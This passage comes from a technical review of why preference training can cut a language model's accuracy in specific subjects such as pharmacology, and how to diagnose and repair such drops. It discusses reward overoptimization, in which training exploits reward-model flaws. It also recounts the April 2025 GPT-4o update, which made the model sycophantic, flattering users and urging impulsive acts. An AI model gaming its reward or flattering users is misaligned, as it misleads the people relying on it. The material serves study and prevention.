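where $a$ and $b$ depend on things such as the size of the reward model and its training set. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gain is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far from the starting model, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

If $a$ and $b$ also differ between subjects, one subject can pass its peak long before the average does. Here is an invented example in which $b$ is 0.25 in both subjects, and $a$ is 1 in history and 0.4 in medicine:

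| Distance $d$ | Gain in history | Gain in medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 6.0 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| 20 | +5.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

The average peaks at a distance of about 6. A developer who watched only the average and stopped there would release a model that was worse at medicine than before training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on length. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only shortcut.

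More recent work relates the safe amount of optimization to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the quality of each possible answer as a random draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that training on $M$ comparisons with a KL budget of $K$ can raise average quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

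where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The product $2pM$ is the largest number of rated answers that one could expect to suit the prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization. The researchers tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

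The theory uses a single $p$ for all prompts, but its logic suggests that different subjects need different KL budgets. If 1,000 rated answers suit a typical cooking prompt, a budget of up to 6.9 is useful, but if only ten suit a pharmacology prompt, the limit is 2.4. Developers normally set one KL penalty for all subjects, so a setting that works for cooking could be too loose for pharmacology.

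These experiments use another model's score, the gold score, as the measure of "true" quality. If neither the gold model nor the smaller reward models penalize a false claim about warfarin, the gold score will not fall when the trained model starts making that claim. The experiments could therefore miss the errors that matter most here.

### Accuracy on factual questions

Benchmarks for reward models show where these errors are likely. A typical item has a prompt, a good answer and one or more bad ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the good answer the highest score.

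*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests six abilities of reward models on 1,865 prompts. For five of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random choice would score 25%. The sixth covers questions with several right answers and uses a different scoring rule. The Factuality test has 475 prompts, and many of its wrong answers come from models told to make subtle errors. The Focus test checks whether a reward model can tell an on-topic answer from ones that miss the point.

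| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 |

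The older Skywork model in the last row almost always recognizes an on-topic answer but picks the wrong answer on 30% of factual prompts. This is what we would expect from a reward model that judges relevance and manner well and facts less well, but a lower score in one column may only mean harder questions, because the test's designers chose how subtle the wrong answers would be. Comparisons within a column are more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the newer Skywork model by 12 points in maths and trails it by nine in factuality, so one overall score can't show which reward model is safer for a given subject.

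Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that these inherited abilities from the language models they were built on. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant beat much larger ones built on Llama at maths, as the Qwen assistants are themselves strong at maths. A reward model built on a language model with little knowledge of pharmacology will probably lack that knowledge too.

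The published factuality score also doesn't separate results by subject. It combines all 475 prompts, which could include history, medicine and film trivia. Two language models labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed, so an error that both missed could be labelled as accurate.

### Legal questions

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed test, covering law. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese, sorted into five levels, from recalling statutes to drafting documents. Random choice would score 50%. General-purpose models acting as judges did best, led by Claude Opus 4.7 at 86.9%. The best fine-tuned reward model scored 78.3%, and several others scored below 70%. Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models trained on general preferences transfer less reliably to law.

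Size explains much of this gap, since the fine-tuned models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and the leading general models are far larger. The table compares fine-tuned reward models with general assistants of the same family and size. The last row uses the average lengths of the better and worse answers at each level.

| Model | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
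| Llama 3.1 8B, general assistant | 68.3 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 63.7 |
| RewardBench 2's model, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, general assistant | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
| *How much longer the better answers are* | *3%* | *18%* | *48%* | *88%* | *14%* |

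The fine-tuned reward models mostly match or beat general assistants of the same size, so training on general preferences doesn't seem to harm legal judgment overall. But it adds little or nothing on knowledge questions, where one Llama reward model scores eight points lower than the assistant. The largest gains are in analysis and decision, where the better answers are much longer than the worse ones. Reward training that mainly taught the models to favour longer answers would produce this pattern, but longer legal analyses may also be better in ways that these models had learned to recognize. Comparing the models' accuracy on pairs of equally long answers would settle which explanation is right.

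A second experiment points more directly to missing knowledge. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3 14B the official answer to each question, its accuracy as a judge rose from 76.6% to 90.7% on knowledge questions but only from 85.0% to 87.8% on analysis questions. Many of its mistakes on the knowledge questions therefore came from not knowing the law.

Judging a text can also be hard when it requires no outside knowledge. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether a summary was supported by an article they were given. Their verdicts matched the human ones 70% to 74% of the time. But the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a much higher score may not be possible.

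### Medicine and everyday questions

The evidence for medicine is weaker. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 32 models that accept images agreed with three general practitioners on which of two answers about a medical image was better. Random choice would score 50%. OpenAI's o1 did best at 68.9%, and the specialized medical models scored between 51% and 58%. The paper also reports results by organ, but each organ has at most 80 cases, so the standard error is at least five points and most of the differences between organs could be chance. The models are also old, and they were answering as judges, not reward models of the kind used in training. The doctors rated qualities such as creativity as well as accuracy.

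*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two reward models agreed with human users about which of two replies was better. Random choice would again agree with them 50% of the time.

| Domain | Arena's own reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

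The first reward model belongs to Arena, the company behind the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and was trained on more than five million human choices. It agrees with users 16 percentage points more often in maths (120 pairs) than in other expert fields (200 pairs), a gap of about 3.6 standard errors.

None of these figures measures correctness. If users in some subject tend to pick the wrong answer, a reward model that always agreed with them would score 100% and do the most harm. Low agreement could mean that the reward model lacks knowledge, that the users are inconsistent, or that the users are wrong and the reward model is right.

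Trying a different reward model may not reveal a blind spot either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. They also found that raising a score on that benchmark from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on seven others. If two reward models share a base model and training data, their agreement about a medical claim is little evidence that the claim is true.

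### Rewards for sounding sure

A reward model can also favour confidence itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from the first RewardBench. When reward models compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, they consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the good answer had the low score and the bad answer had the high one, the reward models preferred the bad answer much more often than before.

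On a test of common sense, fine-tuned models stated a wide range of confidence levels, but after RLHF or DPO they mostly stated high confidence. Across six sets of questions, ordinary RLHF made calibration worse but generally improved accuracy.

Even if this bias is equally strong in every subject, it will do the most harm in the hardest ones, where accuracy is furthest below the higher stated confidence.

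Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. The first trains the reward model further, so that high confidence raises the score of a good answer and lowers that of a bad one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during reinforcement learning:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If $\bar r$ is 1, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.8 when it states 20%. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 with 90% confidence and 0.2 with 20%. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating high confidence only when its answer scores above $\bar r$.

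Both fixes reduced calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. The first lowered Llama 3 8B's error on school maths by 6.4 points compared with ordinary RLHF. But the second treats a high score as a sign of a good answer, so in a subject where the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it will reward high confidence in a well-written error. The first has a similar weakness, because its labels record which answer was preferred, not whether it was right. The tests combined their four professional subjects into one result, so they can't show whether the fixes worked less well in some fields.

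*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) later extended the idea to whether a model should answer at all. It built legal preference pairs in which, if the supplied passages don't contain the answer, the better response is to say so. (Its benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench but is unrelated to the Chinese one.) Random choice would score 50%, and training on these and similar general pairs raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points. The improvement depended heavily on balancing the lengths of the answers. Many of the language models tested as reward models had favoured shorter answers, because their score adds up the log-probabilities of the words and every extra word lowers it. A shortcut such as length can therefore bias different reward models in opposite directions.

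### Uneven gains from verifiable rewards

The gap between subjects can grow without any of these errors. Liu and colleagues note that verifiable rewards are typically used for maths and coding. Suppose such training raises a model's maths score from 50% to 80% while its medicine score stays at 70%. Medicine goes from 20 points ahead of maths to 10 points behind, although the model has lost no medical knowledge. A developer who ranks subjects, or reports each one relative to the average, could easily mistake this for a loss. To detect a real loss, the developer has to compare each subject's score with its own earlier score.

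The evidence on subjects that the training did not cover is mostly reassuring. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with a correctness reward left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. Zeng and colleagues found that this kind of training lowered the calibration error of stated confidence even on factual questions, though only by about one point at 14 billion parameters.

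Factual recall in the Olmo models is a possible exception. PopQA scores fell by 1.0 to 6.6 points in all four during the verifiable-reward stage, but barely changed in the Tülu 3 models. The drops may reflect a change in how the models answer rather than lost knowledge. Either way, they came after preference training, so reward-model errors at that stage could not have caused them.

Uneven gain is a simpler explanation than reward-model errors when maths and coding improve while other subjects stay level. But it can't explain an absolute fall in medicine scores between the checkpoints just before and just after preference training. Verifiable rewards could make reward-model errors more important, because developers then rely on the reward model mainly for answers that no program can check.

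### Does accuracy in a subject predict the trained model's change there?

If a reward model's test scores predicted the damage from training, a developer could test it on medical questions before training anything. The scores do seem to predict results in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers that a Tülu 3 model had written to each question. A reward model's average score on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its choices. Of the six abilities the benchmark tests, factuality was the most predictive, and the maths score predicted results in maths and coding well. But the benchmark was less predictive of results on PopQA, the test closest to plain factual recall.

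The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs from the same fine-tuned model, reward models that scored from about 50% to 69% on the benchmark produced similarly good assistants. Benchmark scores matched the assistant's quality least when the reward model was built on a different starting model from the assistant, and some of these reward models had top scores but hardly improved the assistant. A reward model from the same family as the assistant trains it best but is also likely to lack the same facts.

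Accuracy also leaves out how large the errors are. In the log-odds formula, what matters is the gap between the rewards of the right and wrong answers. Take a model that is right 70% of the time on every question in a subject, with $\beta$ at 0.5, and two possible reward models:

| Reward model | Lead of the right answer when it wins | Lead of the wrong answer when it wins | Accuracy after training |
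|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the right answer on 80% of questions | 0.5 | 3 | 69% |
| Favours the right answer on 60% of questions | 2 | 0.2 | 84% |

The more accurate reward model makes few mistakes, but they are large, so it makes the language model slightly worse. A useful forecast would have to include the size of the reward gaps in each subject as well as the number of correct choices.

No published study seems to have tested such a forecast subject by subject. Malik and colleagues report an average over nine tests for each of the 17 trained assistants, which could hide any relation between a reward model's medical accuracy and its assistant's. A direct test would score each assistant on MMLU's individual subjects, and each reward model on right and wrong answers to the same kinds of question.

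## Finding which cause produced a drop, and repairing it

Without a reliable forecast for each subject, a developer usually has to look for the cause after a drop appears. Suppose a model gives short answers to 500 pharmacology questions. It gets 78% right just before preference training and 70% just after, with 65 answers changing from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. Between two runs of the earlier checkpoint, only about 25 answers change in each direction, so the eight-point fall is real. The developer has to find out whether the model still holds the missing facts, when it stopped producing them, and which part of the training was responsible.

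### Is the knowledge still there?

The easiest test is to read the 65 lost answers. Some may be refusals, and others may be right answers that the grader marked wrong. If there are ten of these and the earlier checkpoint had none, they account for two of the eight points.

The developer can then put solved examples before each question, or make the questions multiple choice, and must test both checkpoints each way. If solved examples raise the earlier checkpoint's score from 78% to 80% and the later one's from 70% to 77%, the gap shrinks from eight points to three, so most of the drop was a failure to elicit knowledge the model still had. If both scores rise by seven points, the gap is unchanged and the examples have recovered none of the loss. Retesting only the 65 lost items would exaggerate the recovery, because the model missed about 25 of them by chance and will answer many of those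 correctly on any rerun.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, give a reason to expect some recovery. In Harmon and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning skews which task the model infers from a prompt rather than erasing its abilities. A model trained to give friendly advice might treat a question about a drug interaction as a request for reassurance. Kotha and colleagues recovered some lost abilities by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for example by translating them into another language. A developer could ask the pharmacology questions in French and compare the two checkpoints' scores. A drop in the French score too would prove little, since preference training can also harm performance in other languages.

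Repeated sampling tests whether the model ever produces the right answer. It works badly with multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among four options has a 94% chance of choosing the right one at least once in ten tries. A correct written answer is much better evidence of knowledge, but failing to get one is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. If the model gives the right answer once in 5,000 tries on average, there is an 82% chance that none of 1,000 samples will contain it.

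### Reading answers from inside the model

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know more than they express. It pairs each right answer to a question with each wrong one, and defines a model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. Two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs, so if the right answer gets the higher score in five of them, the model's knowledge of that question is 83%.

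The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives an answer, or from a probe of its internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions so it could not memorize the test answers. They asked three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, singers' record labels and books' authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

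The probe found more knowledge than the best output-based score did in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The experiment does not show that training hid the knowledge, because these were finished assistants and their base models may have had the same gap. In the pharmacology case, the developer would train one probe on each checkpoint, using other drug questions. If the probes do equally well while the written answers get worse, the facts are probably still in the weights. If the later probe does worse too, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may now store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

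### Brief retraining

Light training on other questions can restore the habit of answering without teaching the missing facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this on a model that knew only invented biographies:

1. They trained the model on statements about 100,000 fictional people, then taught it to answer questions about them.
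2. They trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.
3. They retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training.

The retraining questions contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have kept those facts. However, half of the old questions is a lot of retraining, and real pharmacology is less orderly than a list of invented birthdays. A developer could start with a few hundred history or geography questions in the same format as the pharmacology test, since those cannot teach the model any pharmacology.

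In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how training can hide many facts at once. They trained a model on two sets of biographies, A and B, and then on new ones whose answers overlapped only with B's. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly without collapsing.

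The collapse came from a change that all the facts shared. Early in training, every new example pushed the model towards the same group of answers, those common in the new data, and this moved its internal representations of old and new facts in one direction. If the right answer to an old question scores 5 and an answer in the new group scores 3, a shift that adds 4 to every answer in the new group puts the wrong answer ahead, 7 to 5. The right answer still outranks the others in its own group. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift also interferes with them, and further training reverses it. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do not reverse.

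Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but they were teaching the model new facts rather than training it on preferences. Preference data that reward one kind of answer, such as hedging, might cause a similar shift. If so, the model should do much better in pharmacology when choosing among four drug names than when writing a free-form answer.

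### When the fall began

The next step is to run the test on checkpoints saved throughout training, because the fall may have begun before preference training or after it. The shape of the curve of scores over training also gives clues to the cause.

A steep drop in the first few hundred steps suggests lost access to knowledge or a change of format, because a model is unlikely to erase hundreds of unrelated facts that quickly. A sudden drop later may mean that the run failed. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement-learning runs in which the model abruptly began to refuse questions or write incomplete sentences. The warning signs were shorter replies and a sudden fall in reward. If training overoptimizes a flawed reward, scores should rise and then fall. Lin and colleagues saw that pattern in common-sense questions, while reading and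 translation scores fell throughout.

These clues are only suggestive, since a high learning rate at the start can make any kind of damage look sudden. Testing only the middle checkpoint and then narrowing the search is also risky, because it assumes a steady decline and could miss a rise followed by a fall. The PopQA score of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, for example, rose under DPO and then fell in the next stage.

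### Changing one ingredient at a time

Suppose the drop began midway through RLHF. To find the cause, the developer retrains from the checkpoint just before that stage, changing one thing in each run:

- Specialists relabel the existing pharmacology pairs.
- The same kind of raters label many more pharmacology pairs.
- An answer key replaces the reward model on the existing pharmacology prompts.

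The developer also needs to repeat the original run with a different random seed, to see how much the pharmacology score varies with the seed alone. If 90 of the 500 items change between right and wrong, the standard error of the net change is about $\sqrt{90}/500$, or 1.9 points, before counting that variation. A run that recovers six of the eight lost points is therefore informative, but a recovery of two points could be chance.

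*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) used the same approach on a reward made of several components. Removing any one of them increased the alignment tax on a set of other language tasks. The experiment did not separate results by subject, but it shows that changing one component at a time can locate a source of damage.

The table gives the result that each cause predicts.

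| Cause | Solved examples or another format | Same pairs, expert labels | More pairs, same kind of raters | Answer key, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer wrong answers | Could go either way | Drop shrinks | No better, perhaps worse | Drop shrinks |
| Too few pairs in the subject | Could go either way | Little change | Drop shrinks | Little change |
| Reward-model errors despite correct labels | Could go either way | Little change | Drop may shrink | Drop shrinks |
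| Learned refusals | Drop may shrink | Drop shrinks if experts penalize needless refusals | Drop shrinks if raters prefer answers to refusals | Drop shrinks, because a refusal earns nothing |
| Format failure | Drop mostly disappears | Little change | Little change | Drop may shrink, because the key rewards the expected format |

Tests for hidden knowledge can't distinguish the three main possible causes, because rater errors, thin coverage and reward-model errors could each hide a fact or erase it. Training with an answer key helps with nearly every cause, so a recovery in that run alone is weak evidence for any one of them. Expert relabelling separates rater errors from reward-model errors, because it should help only if the original labels were wrong. Adding more pairs may help with both thin coverage and reward-model errors. Training with an answer key can separate those two, provided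 the prompts stay the same. If the developer also adds thousands of new pharmacology questions, the run changes both the coverage and the reward.

Even the separate runs can leave the cause uncertain. A toy experiment by Yan and colleagues had eight prompts and eight possible answers, and an ideal annotator compared the best answer to each prompt with two random wrong ones. Every label was right, but both the reward model and the model trained on it ended up far from the ideal. Five of the seven wrong answers to each prompt never appeared in the data, so thin coverage had produced a bad reward model. A developer who found this in pharmacology could reasonably blame either the thin coverage or the reward model.

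Before any retraining, it makes sense to sample 200 pairs of pharmacology answers from a late checkpoint and have pharmacologists, ordinary raters and the reward model each choose the better one. The checkpoint should be late because training may have taught the model to write errors that the original pairs did not contain. If the raters agree with the pharmacologists 80% of the time and the reward model only 45%, the reward model is the most likely cause of the drop. If both agree with the pharmacologists only 40% of the time, the most likely cause is the labels. If both usually agree with them, training on other subjects probably changed the pharmacology answers. The standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these cases.

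For DPO, a training run that uses an answer key is almost the same as one that uses expert relabelling, because the key is used to choose the preferred answer in each pair. The developer can instead check whether the trained model's implicit reward correctly ranks new pairs labelled by experts.

### Repairs for each cause

If the drop comes from refusals, the preference data need harmless pharmacology questions where a good answer is preferred to a refusal. If it comes from answers in the wrong format, a better grader or prompt may be all that's needed. If the model is still accurate but its confidence is miscalibrated, recalibrating it by subject is enough.

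If rater errors caused the drop, the repair is to use specialist raters or rubrics. If coverage was thin, it is to add more preference pairs or mix pretraining text into the training. Reward-model errors can be repaired directly by checking responses against an answer key, wherever questions have definite answers. Yan and colleagues instead train several reward models and optimize a weighted mix of the main model's score and the lowest score from the others. This method produced the ideal model in the toy experiment and beat ordinary RLHF on most of their tests with full-size language models. It will not help if the reward models all make the same errors.

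For facts that no test can recover, Harmon and colleagues suggest training the model in short bursts on text about the affected subject, or letting it look facts up, but they did not evaluate either method.

### Averaging the weights

A developer who cannot repeat the preference stage can partly undo it by averaging the weights of the checkpoints on either side:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

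Interpolating between the two checkpoints takes no further training. It can do better than a proportional trade-off if, moving toward the preference-trained checkpoint, pharmacology accuracy falls slowly at first and most of the benefit of preference training comes early. For example, if the accuracy loss grows with $\alpha^2$ and the share of the benefit is $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, a model halfway between the checkpoints has lost only two of the eight points but has 75% of the benefit.

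Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA 3B on conversations, then applied RLHF by repeatedly sampling 32 answers to each prompt and training on the one with the highest reward. Averaging the models from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and scores on other tasks than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on weight changes. Averaging also beat a stronger KL penalty in a separate comparison using reinforcement learning.

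A refined version, with separate ratios for the lower, middle and upper layers, improved Zephyr 7B, a model trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Lin and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2, which in their formula gives the RLHF model only a fifth of the weight. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that alignment did not suffer, so a developer should try several ratios rather than copy this one.

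Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged base models with the finished assistants. Google's Gemma 3 12B had gone from 42.4% to 39.8% on MMLU-Pro during post-training, and its ECE from 0.02 to 0.53. The best merge beat the assistant's accuracy by more than four points and recovered part of the lost calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on graduate science questions, giving the assistant 70% of the weight produced these results:

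| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.5% | not given |
| Assistant | 29.1% | 0.320 |
| Merged | 33.0% | 0.065 |

The test has only a few hundred questions, so the merged model's small lead over the base model could be luck, especially since the researchers picked the best ratio after seeing the scores. The improvement in calibration is much too large to be luck. The merged models also produced more toxic text as the base model's share grew.

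Harmon and colleagues, however, concluded that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. They merged three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and tested two of the merged models on MMLU. Each of these two combined Alibaba's Qwen2.5 assistant with a reasoning model built from it, either OpenThinker or OpenThinker3.

The OpenThinker merge with 80% of the weight on the Qwen assistant averaged 67.3% after correction for guessing, compared with 66.1% for the assistant and 60.0% for OpenThinker. The OpenThinker3 merges failed badly. They got 28% to 33% of the whole test wrong on items that OpenThinker3 had answered correctly before merging. They often repeated words without reaching an answer.

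The third pair involved a coding model. Compared with the more heavily trained model, one merge lost 9.5% of items and gained 10.0%, so its average hardly changed. A second merge, which followed a curve between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, lost 15.3% and gained 7.5%.

Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons for their poor results. The first is that they merged only two checkpoints, while other researchers often merge eight or more. That can't be the main reason, because Lin and Hu and their colleagues also merged only two. The second, which is more convincing for OpenThinker3, is that their checkpoints were unusually far apart. A straight line between two distant sets of weights can pass through models that do not work at all, whereas a preference stage with a KL penalty probably leaves the model close to where it began.

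Distance may not explain the coding pair's results. The paper describes the pair as the Qwen2.5 base model and its coding version, but in seven of eight categories the starting scores match those of the coding base model and the assistant that Alibaba built from it. If those were the models merged, the setup closely resembles the one Hu's team used, but the results differ. The choice of measure also matters, since Lin's and Hu's teams both reported averages, which would have hidden the 9.5% loss in the coding merge.

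Lin and colleagues' setup is the closest match to the pharmacology case, so averaging is worth trying. The developer should choose the ratio on one set of questions and measure the result on another, counting lost items in every subject and repeating the safety tests. Averaging cannot restore anything the earlier checkpoint had already lost.

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) applies a similar idea during training, combining each update with the changes from supervised fine-tuning. It reports higher rewards and less forgetting than averaging after training, but the method requires running the preference stage again.

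### Replay and joint training

In Lin and colleagues' three comparisons, replaying pretraining data during RLHF preserved reading better than averaging did, but preserved common sense and translation less well, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The replayed text was about 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion, so it probably included little that was relevant to many abilities. A developer who already knows that pharmacology knowledge has dropped can replay only pharmacology text, which should work better, although Lin and colleagues did not test this.

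Replay also restored old abilities in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Without old data, their best method was freezing the model's lowest layers, which raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. The other methods, including merging, reached at most 22%. Lin and colleagues also found the lowest layers important, since averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks.

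Joint training combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, so the model keeps training on example answers while it learns what raters prefer. Fernando and colleagues proposed it to remedy the small MMLU loss they found when they ran the two stages in sequence. It would help with pharmacology only if the fine-tuning examples included enough pharmacology, with correct answers.

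## Catching subject-level drops before release

A drop is easiest to repair while the developer still has the intermediate checkpoints and nobody depends on the new model. But a long list of checks can miss a serious fault, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then offered in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this before release. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on April 28.

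The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Results were generally good in the company's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

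The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had been trained to earn. It would be even weaker for pharmacology, where most users can't tell when an answer is wrong. The expert testers might not have noticed either, since they specialized in how a model should behave rather than in medicine.

OpenAI's account includes no accuracy figures by subject, so the case is not evidence that GPT-4o lost any knowledge. It does show that a model can have good average scores and happy users and still have a fault that nobody has tested for. Sycophancy was unusually easy to spot after release because any user could recognize it, whereas a five-point fall in pharmacology accuracy could go unnoticed for months.

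At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch. It has since promised to let problems such as hallucination block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before a release. With that many signals, a few will look bad for any model, so a lab needs to decide in advance which ones can stop a release.

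### A release check by subject

A lab could run a check like this one:

1. Choose subjects by how often users ask about them and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Film trivia is common and harmless, while drug interactions are rarer and dangerous. The lab might tolerate a fall of eight points in the first and three in the second.
2. Write private questions for each subject, have specialists confirm the answers, and keep some questions in reserve.
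3. Before anyone sees a score, fix the subject groups, the prompts, the grader, the size of fall that raises a flag, and who may overrule it.
4. Test the new model, the previous release and the checkpoint from just before preference training.
5. Score accuracy, calibration and refusals separately.
6. Retest any flagged subject on the reserved questions.
7. Send confirmed drops to experts in the subject, who read the lost answers and advise whether the release should wait.

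The two comparisons in step 4 measure different changes. Suppose the previous release scored 80% in pharmacology, the checkpoint before preference training scores 86%, and the new model scores 81%. Users will notice no decline, but preference training has lowered the score by five points, which the lab could try to recover. If the scores are instead 80%, 75% and 76%, users will be worse off, but preference training did not cause the decline.

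Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a slow decline. Four successive drops of two points might each stay below the threshold but add up to eight points. To catch this, the lab can also compare each model with one older release kept as a fixed reference.

Measuring calibration takes more than the expected calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push this error towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The Brier score penalizes this because uniform confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another useful measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A pharmacist who double-checks only low-confidence answers depends on this ranking, even if the percentages are too high.

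Recording refusals separately requires a third category besides right and wrong. Anthropic already uses one, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. On an internal set of hard factual questions, the model was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9%, so it was wrong the other 27%. If preference training moved ten percentage points from "wrong" to "unsure", accuracy would not change, but the model would be much safer to use.

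### How many questions a subject needs

Suppose a lab wants to detect a net fall of three points in one subject, and 10% of the questions change between right and wrong. Losses are then 6.5% of the questions and gains 3.5%. Score each lost item −1, each gained item +1 and every other item 0. If $s$ is the share of items that change and $\Delta$ is the net fall, the scores have a variance of $s - \Delta^2$, or just $s$ if there is no real fall. The number of questions needed for a paired test such as McNemar's is

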